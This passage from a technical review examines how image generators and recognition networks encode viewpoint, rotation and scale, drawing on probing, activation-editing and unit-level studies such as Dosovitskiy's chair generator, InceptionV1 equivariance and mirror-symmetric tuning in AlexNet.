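The result also depends on the objects. For cylinders, PixArt-α's error was 3 degrees inside the range but 68 degrees outside it. How much of a cylinder's top is visible depends on the camera's height as well as its direction, and every view outside the range combined a direction with a height that was new to the probe. For cubes turned differently in each scene, whose faces are no reliable cue to α, the error was 10 degrees. The plane itself changed less. Its cosine and sine directions for cylinders, cubes and scenes with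 other colours, lighting or floors stayed within 11 degrees of those for spheres.

With scanned household objects, the shared plane almost disappeared. A plane fitted to one pair of objects still explained about a quarter of the variance, but different pairs had different planes. Outside the range, the error was 94 degrees for PixArt-α and 14 degrees for Stable Diffusion 1.5. These two models differ in training data and size as well as architecture, so the comparison doesn't show that convolutional networks represent direction better.

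### Editing the plane in PixArt-α

To find out whether PixArt-α uses the plane, Ding edited the activations inside the two squares at block 6 and then decoded α from later blocks. One edit removed the plane by setting each sphere's two coordinates in it to their average. Another shifted them to the values for the direction 180 degrees away. As controls, Ding made similar edits to a random plane and to six other directions that together contain at least as much variance as the original plane.

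| Edit at block 6 | Error at block 7 | Error at the last block |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 6.7° | 7.1° |
| Remove the plane | 36.6° | 13.1° |
| Remove six other directions | 8.8° | 8.2° |
| Remove a random plane | 7.0° | 7.0° |
| Turn the plane by 180° | 95.2° | 28.8° |
| Turn a random plane by 180° | 27.1° | 11.0° |

Removing the plane damaged the information about viewing direction in later blocks much more than removing the six other directions did, even though removing those six changed the network's noise prediction almost four times as much. Later blocks therefore get much of this information from the plane. But turning the plane did not establish the opposite viewing direction. At block 7 the decoded angle was about 90 degrees from both the original and the opposite direction, and by the last block it had mostly returned to the original. The network evidently has other sources of information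 about the original view.

Ding then tried to rotate the view in finished pictures. Ding ran the generation process backwards from each render to find a noisy starting point that reproduces it, which worked well for 8 of 16 renders. Ding regenerated these 8 and, at every step, set the plane's coordinates in blocks 2 to 12 to those of a view 90 or 180 degrees away. Ding measured the resulting view by finding the most similar render of the same scene.

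The view changed by only 1.9 degrees on average when the requested change was 90 degrees, and by 1.0 degree when it was 180 degrees. The largest change in any picture was about 7 degrees. The relative sizes of the spheres also did not change as they should have. In the correct views at 90 degrees, the area of the blue sphere relative to the red one typically fell to about 39 per cent of its original value, but in the edited pictures it rose by about 7 per cent. The edits did change the spheres' material, the shadows and the floor's texture.

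A second method changed the noisy picture instead of the activations. At each step, Ding calculated which change to the picture would bring the probe's estimate closer to a view 90 degrees away, and added some of that change. The estimate could get within 10 degrees of the target, but the camera did not move. The spheres changed colour, and stronger edits spoiled the floor and lighting. This happened because the probe receives input only from the spheres, so recolouring them was an easier way to alter its estimate than redrawing the scene. The spheres occupy 5 per cent of the picture but received 42 per cent of the change, making it about 14 times denser there than on the floor and background.

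Unit A, the hypothetical unit described earlier, encoded azimuth but affected nothing after it. The plane in PixArt-α does affect later blocks, so its failure to control the view is more surprising. Ding's explanation is that the network sets the viewpoint from evidence spread across the floor, shadows and background, which the plane at the spheres doesn't affect. A group of units can therefore encode the viewing direction and pass it on without determining the view the network draws.

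The negative result is limited to eight pictures, one network and two spheres. The two squares cover only about 1 per cent of the picture, whereas Chen and colleagues edited activations across the whole grid when they moved objects. Ding did not test applying a viewpoint direction at every patch, which might work better. Ding also chose the starting point to reproduce the original view, so it works against any change, although Chen and colleagues kept the original noise too and still moved the objects.

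### Single neurons and sparse features

The most direct comparison of neurons with directions comes from Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*. They studied SDXL Turbo, a diffusion model with a U-Net that can generate a picture in one to four steps. Their main tool was the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to write a vector of activations h as a sum

h ≈ s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + sₙfₙ

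in which most of the numbers s are zero. Each f is a direction in the activations, called a feature. In the main experiments, each autoencoder had 5,120 features to choose from and used up to 160 of them at each position.

For each test, Surkov and colleagues generated two pictures from the same noise, with prompts that differed in one respect. They then regenerated the second picture, adding features from the first inside the outline of the relevant object and subtracting some of the second picture's own features. They did the same with neurons, and also tried copying all of a block's activations. Each of the four blocks they studied has 51,200 neurons.

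One of the nine kinds of change was pose, with 20 examples. In every category except deleting an object, the features brought the picture closer to the desired prompt, for a given amount of visual change, than neurons or whole activations did. Neurons also changed the pictures to a useful degree, but Surkov and colleagues transferred them in ranked groups and did not report what any one neuron does to pose. Their two scores measure similarity to the prompt and distance from the original picture, so they can't be used to determine how far an object turned.

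The location of the pose features is also unclear. Surkov and colleagues offer a preliminary hypothesis that a block in the shrinking half of the U-Net determines the picture's composition, while a block in the enlarging half adds detail. But for changes of pose, most of the features they selected by ranking came from the block in the enlarging half.

*Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) found directions without labels by applying principal component analysis to the activations at the narrowest part of a U-Net for many random pictures. Some directions changed pose, while others changed age, gender or smile. Small changes along random directions had little effect, and large ones quickly ruined the picture. These results resemble those for GANs, and the evidence is again a selection of edited pictures. Each direction combines many activations,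 so the results aren't evidence that a single unit controls pose.

More recent work gives reasons for caution about both features and fixed directions. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Scope*, applied sparse autoencoders to diffusion transformers and noted that knowing what a feature represents doesn't show that the feature can control the image. Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found that FLUX's activations follow curved paths for properties such as age and hair curliness. When they prompted the model for five stages of each property, the activations for the three middle stages did not lie on the straight line between the first and last. Moving along that line tended to leave the appearance unchanged at first, then change it abruptly to the final one.

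Butt and colleagues replaced the line with a fitted curve, which gave smoother changes. They did not test viewpoint, but a straight line fits azimuth even less well, because azimuth returns to its starting point after a full turn. This mismatch can't explain why Ding's edits failed, because Ding set both coordinates of the plane and so followed the curve.

### Changing the view through the prompt

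The strongest evidence that a diffusion model can be steered to a different viewpoint without retraining comes from its text input. *Viewpoint Textual Inversion* (Burgess, Wang and Yeung-Levy, 2023) uses a small network to convert camera parameters into a vector that acts as a word in the prompt, placed before text such as "a photo of a statue". Burgess and colleagues trained this network to reproduce photographs taken from known camera positions and left all of Stable Diffusion's weights unchanged.

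Burgess and colleagues first trained the small network on six photographs of a single scene. The model then generated convincing new views from camera positions between those of the photographs, but for positions beyond them it generated the right objects from the wrong direction. They argue that six photographs are too few to teach a model how viewpoint works, so the small network must have learned to use a control that Stable Diffusion already had. The interpolated views support this, because the training didn't specify what an intermediate vector should produce. But the control worked only for the scene in the photographs, so it was entangled with the objects there.

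They then trained one viewpoint network on 88 scenes, with a separate invented word for each scene. The viewpoint word also worked in new prompts, such as one for a brown teddy bear, but the backgrounds resembled those of the training scenes. Given one photograph of a new scene, the method could draw other views of it, which Burgess and colleagues describe as solving the problem of extrapolation. These views are far from the photograph, but the 88 training scenes had already densely covered the camera positions, so the test is closer to combining a new scene with familiar views than to producing a view outside the training range.

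Burgess and colleagues call their evidence for the single-scene control qualitative, and say that the viewpoint word is not fully general and that the method makes errors in the exact pose. The control is also far from a single unit, because the small network has 140,000 weights and produces a different vector for each U-Net layer and noise level. The method shows that Stable Diffusion can draw a scene from several viewpoints given suitable input, but it does not identify which units inside the model control the viewpoint.

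Describing the viewpoint in ordinary words is much less effective. Lu, Fowlkes and Berg (2026), in *Camera Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Learning Viewpoint Tokens*, asked GPT-5 for a white sedan from three different angles and got almost the same orientation each time. According to *DiTailed* (2026), image-editing models also often get the requested viewpoint entirely wrong unless they are specially trained for the task.

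Lu and colleagues also supply the camera position as an invented word. They compute it from the sine and cosine of the azimuth, together with the elevation, the distance and two angles for the camera's aim. Unlike Burgess and colleagues, they also retrained the image generator, so their results concern what a generator can learn rather than what it already contained. Their main generator, Harmon, is built around a language model instead of a standard diffusion network.

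Lu and colleagues tested their method on 37 kinds of object, 11 of which were absent from their training data. A separate network estimated the azimuth in each generated picture. The mean error was 18.1 degrees and the median 7.6, so a minority of pictures must have been far off. An earlier method, Compass Control, had a mean error of 31.1 degrees. Its viewpoint words were also tied to the objects in its training pictures. When prompted for Santa Claus, a dolphin or a rabbit, it generated one of its training objects, such as a lion or a sofa, 94 per cent of the time. Lu and colleagues' method showed no obvious sign of this problem with the same three prompts.

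## Are there neurons tuned to viewpoint, rotation and scale in recognition networks?

A recognition network takes a picture and outputs a label, so increasing a unit's activation cannot rotate a chair in its output. Its units can still encode pose. Switching a unit off can change the label or the network's confidence in it, which shows whether the unit is needed to recognize objects, but not whether it controls viewpoint.

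It isn't obvious that a recognition network should have units tuned to pose. It has to label a mug as a mug from every angle, so its last layers gain nothing from encoding the angle. But a mug looks very different with its handle to the right than with its handle hidden, and the earlier layers have to respond to both views before later layers can treat them alike.

### Selectivity and invariance

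In 2022, researchers at Harvard, MIT and Fujitsu published a way to score single units for this. They record a unit's average activation for every combination of category and viewpoint and rescale the values to lie between 0 and 1. Here is an invented unit with three categories and three viewpoints:

| | Front | Diagonal | Side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Bus | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
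| Tank | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Selectivity measures how much more active the unit is for its preferred viewpoint than for the others:

S = (â − ā) / (â + ā)

where â is the average for the preferred viewpoint and ā the average for the rest. This unit prefers the front, with â = 0.8 and ā = 0.15, so S is 0.68. Invariance measures how little the category matters within the preferred viewpoint:

I = 1 − (highest activation − lowest activation)

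For the front views this is 1 − (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.8. Exchanging rows and columns in the same formulas gives the unit a selectivity for category of only 0.07. Its selectivity for viewpoint is higher, so it counts as a viewpoint unit. Its specialisation score, the geometric mean √(S × I), is 0.74.

The selectivity score favours units that each respond to one view. Suppose a unit's activation rises evenly from 0 to 1 over five viewpoints and does not depend on the category. All five views can be read from its activation, yet its selectivity is only 0.45. A unit that is active for one view and inactive for the other four scores 1.

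### Cars from the wrong side

The researchers used these scores to study new combinations of familiar objects and familiar views. One of their datasets, Biased-Cars, has 15,000 realistic renders of five car models, with azimuths from 0 to 90 degrees divided into five bins of 18 degrees. Another has photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable, in six categories and from six azimuths. Two more use handwritten digits, one with nine positions in place of viewpoints and the other with nine sizes.

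For each dataset they made a grid of categories and viewpoints and withheld one cell in every row and column from all training. From the remaining cells they built training sets that differed in the number of combinations but had the same total number of pictures. Every category and every viewpoint appeared in training, so the withheld cells test only whether a network can handle new combinations of familiar categories and viewpoints. In the turntable data, for example, a training set with half of all combinations shows each category from three of the six azimuths.

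The networks classified both the category and the viewpoint in each picture. Their score was the geometric mean of the two accuracies, so a network with 90 per cent accuracy on category and 40 per cent on viewpoint would score 60 per cent. As the number of category and viewpoint combinations in training grew, the score rose substantially on withheld combinations and fell somewhat on new pictures of trained combinations.

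Architecture also made a large difference. A shared network uses the same convolutional layers for category and viewpoint and splits only at the end, whereas the separate design trains a network for each. The shared network did as well or slightly better on trained combinations, but the separate networks did much better on withheld ones. Networks that split partway through fell in between. Doubling the width of the shared network barely helped, so the separate networks' advantage did not come from having more units.

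In the last convolutional layer of the shared networks, about half the units were category units and half were viewpoint units, but this ratio shifted if training gave one task more weight. In the separate networks, all units specialised in their own network's task. Specialisation scores and accuracy on withheld combinations both rose with the number of training combinations, and both were higher in the separate networks.

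The researchers concluded that specialisation makes this kind of generalisation easier. That is plausible, but the evidence about the units is correlational. Changing the training data or splitting the network changes many things besides specialisation. The researchers report no experiment in which they switched off the most specialised units, or made units less specialised, and measured the effect on withheld combinations.

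These networks also received viewpoint labels, as the chair generator did. They were trained to name viewpoints, so it is not very surprising that they contain viewpoint units.

### A turning mug

In *The Toybox Dataset of Egocentric Visual Object Transformations*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2018) filmed people turning, shifting and zooming handheld household objects and toys. They took Inception v3, a network trained only to name objects in ImageNet photographs, and retrained only its last layer on the 12 Toybox categories. They then recorded the activity of the 2,048 units just before that layer in response to video of a mug making two full turns.

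Some units stayed active throughout, some stayed silent, and others rose and fell as the mug turned. To separate them, Wang and colleagues applied a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly a signal repeats at a given rate. If a(t) is a unit's activation at frame t of a video with T frames, the amplitude at a rate of four cycles per video is proportional to the length of the pair

( Σ a(t) cos(2π·4t/T), Σ a(t) sin(2π·4t/T) )

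A unit's amplitude is large if its activation peaks four times during the video and near zero if its activation is constant. Some units with large amplitudes fired when the mug's handle was visible at the side, and others fired when the handle was in front of the mug or behind it.

Four cycles in two turns is two cycles per turn, so a unit that follows this rhythm exactly has the same activation when the mug's handle points left as when it points right. It encodes that the handle sticks out, but not the mug's azimuth over the full circle. A plain cup, which looks nearly the same from all sides, produced weaker oscillations than a mug or a car. Both facts are more consistent with units that detect a visible part than with units that represent an angle.

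Wang and colleagues then set units to zero and measured the network's output for "mug" on 100 ImageNet photographs of mugs. Silencing random units lowered the output in proportion to the number silenced. Silencing the units with the largest amplitudes first lowered it much faster, until it stopped falling after about 700 units. The output for "cup" also fell, but the output for "car" fell no faster than with random units. Silencing only the 20 or so units with the largest amplitudes slightly raised the network's confidence in "cup", as one would expect if these units detect handles.

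So the network uses these units to recognise mugs. It is less clear whether their variation with the angle matters, because a random sample includes many units that are inactive for mugs, and silencing those has no effect on recognising them. A fairer comparison would silence units that are just as active for mugs but whose activity stays constant as the mug turns.

### Where scale fades

If a network only has to predict the label, pose should be easier to read in its early layers than in its late ones. Yan and Huang tested this for scale in *Do CNNs Encode Data Augmentations?* (2020), using ResNet-18, another network trained on ImageNet. They cut two crops of the same object from each photograph, trimming between 50 and 90 per cent of the box around it and enlarging the rest to full size. They then trained a linear probe to identify which crop was more enlarged.

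The probe receives the average activation of every channel, which removes most information about where things are, and computes a score f(x) for each crop. If v₁ and v₂ are the true enlargements, training minimises

log(1 + exp(−sgn(v₁ − v₂) · (f(x₁) − f(x₂))))

where sgn is 1 or −1 depending on which crop is more enlarged. If the more enlarged crop scores 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13, and if it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. The probe therefore never needs an absolute size, which would be hard to define for both a dog and a teapot.

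With activations from the whole network, it chose correctly for 90 per cent of new pairs. Probes on the raw pixels or on their spatial frequencies did no better than guessing, at about 46 per cent. Yan and Huang also tried one block of layers at a time, and did the same for stretching:

| Block of ResNet-18 | More enlarged? | More stretched? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.2% | 78.7% |
| 2 | 92.8% | 86.3% |
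| 3 | 89.1% | 88.8% |
| 4 | 90.0% | 87.2% |
| 5 | 85.1% | 79.1% |
| 6 | 82.9% | 62.8% |

Yan and Huang interpret the decline as normalisation, in which the network encodes scale early and then removes it. The figures support this well for stretching, but for scale the probe's accuracy is still 83 per cent at the last block, where guessing gives 50, so much of the information remains. A second task, in which the crops showed more or less of the surroundings, was harder, with 69 per cent accuracy for the whole network. Yan and Huang did not run the probe on an untrained network, as Chen and colleagues did with Stable Diffusion, so some of the accuracy may come from convolution itself rather than from what the network learned. The probe also combines all the channels, so its success shows that a direction encodes scale but provides little evidence about single units.

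Aubry and Russell found a similar decline for viewpoint. They split the variance of a layer's activations into a share for each property and a remainder that comes only from combinations of properties. In AlexNet and two other recognition networks, viewpoint's share shrank over the last layers. The results were more mixed for small black rectangles that varied in position and shape. Between AlexNet's last convolutional stage and its second fully connected layer, position's share fell from 50 to 34 per cent, while the share for width-to-height ratio rose from under 10 to 37 per cent.

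That looks like the opposite of Yan and Huang's result for stretching, but the tasks differ. A stretched photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so the network can ignore the stretching. Only its proportions distinguish a rectangle from other rectangles, so keeping them helps a network that recognises objects by shape.

### Rotated and rescaled copies of one detector

Probes can show where a network contains information about pose, but not how its units represent it. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) examined the units and weights of InceptionV1, also trained on ImageNet, and found that many units are transformed copies of one another. For instance, ten units in one layer detect curves, each at a different orientation. According to *Curve Detectors*, each unit responds most to its own orientation and less as the curve rotates away from it,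 and together the ten units cover all orientations.

No single curve detector encodes orientation over a full turn, consistent with the argument that a circle needs at least two units. If the ten were evenly spaced, turning the picture by 36 degrees would move each detector's activation to its neighbour. Olah and colleagues call this equivariance. StyleGAN3's designers built the same property into their generator, but here nobody designed it, and the rotation moves activations between units. The match is approximate, and in some families a copy is missing.

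InceptionV1 represents size similarly, with circle detectors for many sizes. Detectors for small circles are usually in early layers and those for large circles in later layers. The network therefore encodes a circle's size by which detector responds, and often by which layer that detector is in. A search within one layer for a unit whose activation rises with size would miss this.

The weights have the same symmetry. A circle detector takes input from curve detectors in all orientations, and the weights from each one are a rotated version of the weights from the others. However the picture is rotated, some of the curve detectors respond, and the circle detector's total input stays about the same, even though each curve detector's response depends on rotation.

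In the middle layers, rotated copies become rarer and mirrored pairs more common. *Zoom In*, an earlier account of such circuits, describes separate detectors for left-facing and right-facing dogs, whose outputs the network then combines. If, for example, a left-facing dog gives the two detectors activations of 0.9 and 0, and a right-facing dog gives 0 and 0.9, a unit that adds them has an activation of 0.9 in both cases. This unit detects a dog's head in either pose, but its activation no longer distinguishes the two directions, which are still represented separately in the previous layer.

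These detectors come closer to viewpoint tuning than the curve detectors. A curve detector responds to the orientation of a line in the picture, which is in-plane rotation on a small scale. Turning a dog from left profile to right profile is a change of viewpoint, but because a dog's two sides look alike, the new view is roughly the mirror image of the old one. A network can therefore handle this turn with flipped weights alone, without any information about the hidden side. Olah and colleagues also mention that a network trained on scenes has units that are copies of each other for different camera perspectives, but they give little detail.

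Much of this evidence consists of families picked out by eye, and Olah and colleagues warn that researchers doing qualitative work can fool themselves. As a check, they trained a network in which half the units had to come in 16 rotated copies. It recognised objects very poorly, but it learned counterparts of many of the families in InceptionV1, including the curve detectors. *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) measured learned equivariance and found that training on altered copies of the pictures, smaller networks and convolutional designs all made it stronger.

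### Why left and right profiles look the same

In one region of the macaque brain, neurons that respond to faces fire at different rates for a profile and a frontal view, but at nearly the same rate for the left and right profiles. *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* (Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern in AlexNet and investigates its cause.

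They rendered 225 objects in nine categories from nine azimuths, from −90 to 90 degrees. For each object and layer they calculated D(j, k), the dissimilarity between the activations for views j and k, and the dissimilarity between the activations for view j and the mirror image of view k. The index of mirror-symmetric tuning is the correlation between these two dissimilarities over all pairs of views except those involving the frontal one. It is high if the layer's activations differ between views but are similar for each view and its mirror image.

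For faces, chairs, aeroplanes, tools and animals, the index was below 0.1 throughout the convolutional layers and jumped above 0.6 at the first fully connected layer. For cars and boats, it was high from the first layer, because their front and back halves are also roughly alike. The jump did not occur in an untrained AlexNet.

The explanation has two steps. Let g flip a picture from left to right and let f produce the maps of the last convolutional layer. Training makes these maps approximately equivariant, so the mirrored picture produces mirrored maps. The next layer then pools each map over all positions with some function h, such as the average, which ignores the order of the positions:

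h(f(g(x))) = h(g(f(x))) = h(f(x))

If one row of a map is (0, 3, 1, 0) for a left profile, it is (0, 1, 3, 0) for the right profile, and both average 1. A frontal view may give (0, 1, 1, 0), with an average of 0.5. The pooled unit's value therefore differs between profile and frontal views but not between left and right profiles.

Farzmahdi and colleagues tested both steps. When they replaced the first fully connected layer with a plain average over positions, the index hardly changed, so that layer doesn't require special weights to produce the symmetry. To measure the effect of training, they trained the same small network on four sets of pictures and tested it on faces.

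| Training pictures | Labels | Mirror-symmetric tuning for faces |
|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles | ten categories | considerable |
| House-number digits | ten digits | very low |
| Digits, half of them mirrored | a mirrored 7 is still a 7 | considerable |
| The same pictures | a mirrored 7 is a category of its own | low |

The last two networks were trained on the same pictures and differed only in their labels, so the symmetry comes from having to give mirror images the same label. This is stronger evidence about causes than a correlation between units and accuracy, because Farzmahdi and colleagues changed only the supposed cause. None of the four training sets was a collection of faces.

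Farzmahdi and colleagues mostly analyzed whole layers, but they also counted single units. Earlier researchers had found mirror-symmetric units in networks with random weights. Farzmahdi and colleagues confirmed this, but with a stricter criterion they found more than twice as many in the first fully connected layer of a trained network. A vision transformer lacked mirror-symmetric tuning, so their explanation may not extend beyond convolutional networks.

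A mirror-symmetric unit responds the same way to a face turned left or right by the same angle, just as the cosine of azimuth is the same for both. To recover the face's direction, a later layer would also need units that respond differently to the two sides.

### Aeroplanes in new orientations

In *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021) tested whether networks can recognise an object from angles that were missing from its training images. They trained networks to tell 50 aeroplanes apart, showing between 10 and 40 of them in every orientation and the others only in a narrow set, for example turning freely about one axis but hardly at all about the other two. They then tested whether the networks could identify these other aeroplanes in the remaining orientations, where guessing would be right 2 per cent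 of the time.

The more aeroplanes the network had seen from all sides, the better it identified the rest in new orientations, but mainly when these were in-plane rotations of familiar views. It also identified aeroplanes in orientations close to a familiar one, and in some that had the same outline as a familiar one, such as an aeroplane from behind when training had shown it from the front. In the remaining orientations, accuracy was at chance or below.

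To check this description, Cooper and colleagues turned it into a formula. Any change from one orientation to another is a single rotation by some angle φ about some axis e. If c is the direction of the camera, two of the terms are

A = 1 − φ/π and E = |c · e|

each taken for whichever familiar orientation gives the largest value. An orientation 18 degrees from a familiar one has A = 0.9. E is 1 if the axis points along the line of sight, which makes the change purely in-plane, and 0 if the axis is at right angles to it. Two further terms do the same for matching outlines. A weighted curve fitted to the four terms correlated with the networks' accuracy at more than 0.8 in every condition. For angular figures made of blocks, which hide parts of themselves as they turn, closeness was the best single predictor, while for aeroplanes and cars it was in-plane rotation. Three other architectures,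 including a vision transformer, behaved the same way on aeroplanes.

They then looked at units in the second-to-last layer. For one unit and one aeroplane, let p be the average activation in the familiar orientations and q the average in a set of new ones. The invariance score is

1 − |q − p| / (q + p)

With p = 0.8 and q = 0.6, the invariance score is 0.86. Only strongly active units counted, because a unit that is silent in both cases would otherwise score as perfectly invariant. Scores were higher for the orientations the networks handled well, and rose with accuracy. Scores for aeroplanes seen from a few angles closely followed those for aeroplanes seen from all angles.

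Cooper and colleagues suggest that units learn from the fully seen aeroplanes to detect a feature, such as a type of tail, in many orientations, and that this helps the network recognise any other aeroplane with the same feature. The evidence is again correlational, because they did not remove the invariant units to test whether recognition of the partly seen aeroplanes suffered.

Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that the suggestion also leaves a puzzle. The network received the fully seen aeroplanes in all orientations, so it could have learned tolerance to turns in depth from them too, yet its recognition of the others hardly improved. They speculate that the cause is parts of the aeroplane hiding one another. An in-plane rotation keeps every visible part in view, so a rotated copy of a detector can still find it, but a turn in depth may hide the tail and reveal the nose.

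The earlier experiment with cars and toy vehicles gave more encouraging results for turns in depth. But a network trained on many combinations in that experiment had seen each object from most of the available sides, whereas the partly seen aeroplanes had appeared only within a narrow band. The researchers did rule out that the improvement came from smaller gaps between trained and withheld angles. It is also much easier to tell apart five cars than 50 aeroplanes.

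Cooper and colleagues also rotated all the training pictures at random within the plane. For aeroplanes shown in only some orientations during training, the networks then performed well in the new orientations where they had already had some success without this rotation.

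## Can generators produce views, rotations and sizes absent from training?

To produce an object in a new orientation, a generator has to draw everything visible, including parts that no training picture showed from that angle, whereas a recognition network can identify an aeroplane from one familiar part, such as the tail. How hard this is for the generator depends on which sense of "unseen" applies. A success may or may not be evidence about neurons, depending on whether the experimenter changed the generator's input, moved along a direction in its latent code, or changed activations inside it.

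In their generalisation tests on the chair generator, Dosovitskiy and colleagues changed only the input, but the tests cover all three senses of "unseen".

| Requested picture | Missing from training | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| A chair from a new side, with all sides of other chairs in training | this side of this chair | new combination |
| A chair from a new side, with gaps for every chair | this side of every chair | interpolation |
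| A chair from a new height, with tables in training | this height for chairs | new combination |
| A table from 50 to 90 degrees above | this height for every object | extrapolation |
| A chair smaller than in the renders | this size for every chair | extrapolation |

The second row assumes that the gaps were at the same azimuths for every chair.

### Filling in the missing sides

Dosovitskiy and colleagues put a random 10 per cent of the chairs in a target set and the rest in a source set. They then trained networks on 15, 8, 4, 2 or 1 views of each target chair, together with either every view of the source chairs or the same limited number. To save time, they had these networks generate images of only 64 by 64 pixels.

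If the views are evenly spaced, 15 views leave gaps of 24 degrees and 4 views leave gaps of 90. With 15 views per target chair, adding complete source chairs to the training set made the rotation smoother and preserved more detail. With 8 or fewer, the networks trained without complete source chairs no longer interpolated satisfactorily. The networks trained with them still drew reasonable pictures of chairs that had appeared in training from only one side, although details such as the shape of the armrests were lost. Complete source chairs also reduced the squared error on the missing views, most of all when the target chairs had few views.

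The architecture helps to explain how one picture can be enough. Each target chair has its own entry in the identity list, and the 512 weights from that entry to FC1 are the only ones it doesn't share with the other chairs. Training on the single picture therefore has to find suitable values for those 512 weights. The shared weights, learned from the source chairs, supply the sides that the picture doesn't show.

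The network might still be doing something simpler, such as copying pictures of the most similar source chair. To check this, Dosovitskiy and colleagues built a method that explicitly works this way. For each available view of a target chair, it finds the closest match among the source chairs, then blends those matches' pictures of the missing view. They measured similarity by either pixel colours or a standard description of edge directions. The edge description found chairs of a more similar kind, but pixel colours gave lower errors.

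The network with complete source chairs had a lower error than this method for every number of views, so blending whole pictures can't fully explain its results. The network could still be copying smaller pieces, such as the legs from one source chair and the back from another. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found the evidence strongest when many views of the target chair were available, so the comparison is least conclusive for a chair known from only one side, which is the most impressive case.

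Zamyatin and Filchenkov (2017), in *Learning to Generate Chairs with Generative Adversarial Nets*, repeated the interpolation test with a GAN. They left every second view out of the training data, leaving gaps of about 23 degrees. None of the standard GAN designs they tried could interpolate the viewpoint accurately. They therefore kept the chair generator's fully connected layers and trained the discriminator to also reject real pictures paired with the wrong viewpoint. The penalty for accepting such a pair was proportional to ‖v − v′‖², where v is the true viewpoint and v′ the wrong one, so it was small when the viewpoint was nearly correct. The resulting chairs were sharper than those from training on squared error. The evidence for interpolation is a set of example pictures, and the gaps were no wider than in the easiest of the earlier tests.

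### Heights that only tables had

The chair renders show elevations of 20 and 30 degrees, while the table renders cover 0 to 40 degrees in steps of 10. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained one network on chairs alone and another on chairs and tables, then used both to generate chairs at elevations missing from the chair renders. The network trained on chairs alone hardly generalised. The network trained on both generated convincing chairs at the new elevations, though not always at exactly the elevation requested. For one chair, the images for 0 and 10 degrees did not match those elevations well.

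This transfer is possible because chairs and tables share the camera input and the layers that process it. The second network had received an elevation of 0 degrees many times, but never with a chair, whereas the first network had to extrapolate from two elevations only 10 degrees apart.

Tables seen from 50 to 90 degrees are a stricter test, since neither tables nor chairs appeared from so high up in training. Dosovitskiy and colleagues report that the network trained on both predicted these views fairly well, and better than a network trained on tables alone. The chairs didn't supply higher views, because their elevations stop at 30 degrees. They suggest that modelling two kinds of object forces the network to learn general 3D geometry. A simpler explanation may be that any additional training objects would have helped. Adding more tables instead of chairs would have tested this.

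Geometry also makes this extrapolation easier than it sounds. When the camera rises above a table, no large new surface comes into view, because the top is already visible at 40 degrees and the legs gradually disappear beneath it. From far away, the top's apparent depth at elevation e is proportional to sin e. At 40 degrees it is 0.64 of the full depth, so the network has to stretch it by a factor of about 1.6 to draw the view from directly above. This continues a trend that runs through all five training elevations. There is no such trend to continue for a chair's unseen back, which the network could draw only because its training images included the backs of other chairs.

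### Smaller chairs and the zoom neuron

The training procedure enlarged chairs by up to 35 per cent and never shrank them. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues used the zoom input to request smaller chairs, the network drew them successfully. This extrapolation in scale surprised the researchers. The evidence is one row of pictures, with no measurement of how closely the chairs' size matched the request.

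Dosovitskiy and colleagues did not manipulate the zoom neuron in FC4 in this experiment, so the result is not evidence of that neuron's role. They changed the inputs in all the tests described so far, and found the transformation neurons in separate experiments. They also report the single-unit experiments for one version of the network, but used a deeper version for most of the other tests.

The zoom neuron may not be able to shrink a chair. If its activation is zero at 100 per cent zoom and rises as the chair grows, ReLU prevents it from falling when someone requests 80 per cent, so other units would have to make the chair smaller. If its activation is already positive at 100 per cent, it could fall and contribute to the change. Recording the neuron's activation while reducing the requested zoom would distinguish the two cases. The experiment with the neuron shows that it enlarges chairs,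 and the experiment with the input shows that the network can draw sizes outside the training range, but together they don't show that the neuron helps produce those sizes.

### A direction learned from edited pictures

An ordinary GAN has no input for zoom, so the experimenter first needs a direction that has this effect. Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "Steerability" of Generative Adversarial Networks*, learned one without labels. For zoom in BigGAN, a training step works as follows:

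1. Choose a random code z and a random zoom factor, up to four times larger or smaller. Let α be the factor's logarithm.
2. Generate the picture G(z) and resize it with ordinary image processing. The result, edit(G(z), α), is the target.
3. Generate a second picture, G(z + αw), from the shifted code.
4. Adjust w to bring the second picture closer to the target, and leave the generator's weights unchanged.

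Over many such steps, training minimises the average of

‖G(z + αw) − edit(G(z), α)‖²

over random codes and zoom factors. The comparison leaves out pixels for which the target has no content, such as the border around a shrunken picture, so the generator has to fill those in. The logarithm turns multiplication into addition. Two steps of log 2 add up to log 4, so doubling the size twice takes the code twice as far in the same direction.

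For small α, we can work out which w is best. Let J be the matrix that gives the rate at which each pixel changes with each entry of the code, and let t be the rate at which each pixel changes as the picture begins to grow. Then

G(z + αw) ≈ G(z) + αJw

edit(G(z), α) ≈ G(z) + αt

The two G(z) terms cancel, which leaves the average of α²‖Jw − t‖². Setting its derivative with respect to w to zero gives

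w = (average of JᵀJ)⁻¹ (average of Jᵀt)

J and t differ from picture to picture, but w has to be the same for all of them, so it is a compromise. In this formula, the generator can produce only changes of the form Jw, which can limit the variations it produces. If no change to the code enlarges a particular cat, no choice of w will do so. The approximation fails for large steps, and Jahanian and colleagues found w numerically from 20,000 codes.

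They also considered letting the direction depend on the code. Suppose F(z) is the direction at z, and z₁ = z + αF(z) is the code after one step. Two steps of size α should have the same effect as one of size 2α, so

z + 2αF(z) = z₁ + αF(z₁)

and therefore F(z) = F(z₁). The direction stays the same along the path, which makes the path straight. Jahanian and colleagues conclude that F is the same for every starting code, which goes further than the equation does, although in practice their network did learn to ignore z. To get curved paths, they trained a second kind of network that takes one small step of fixed size, and applied it repeatedly.

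### How far the objects moved

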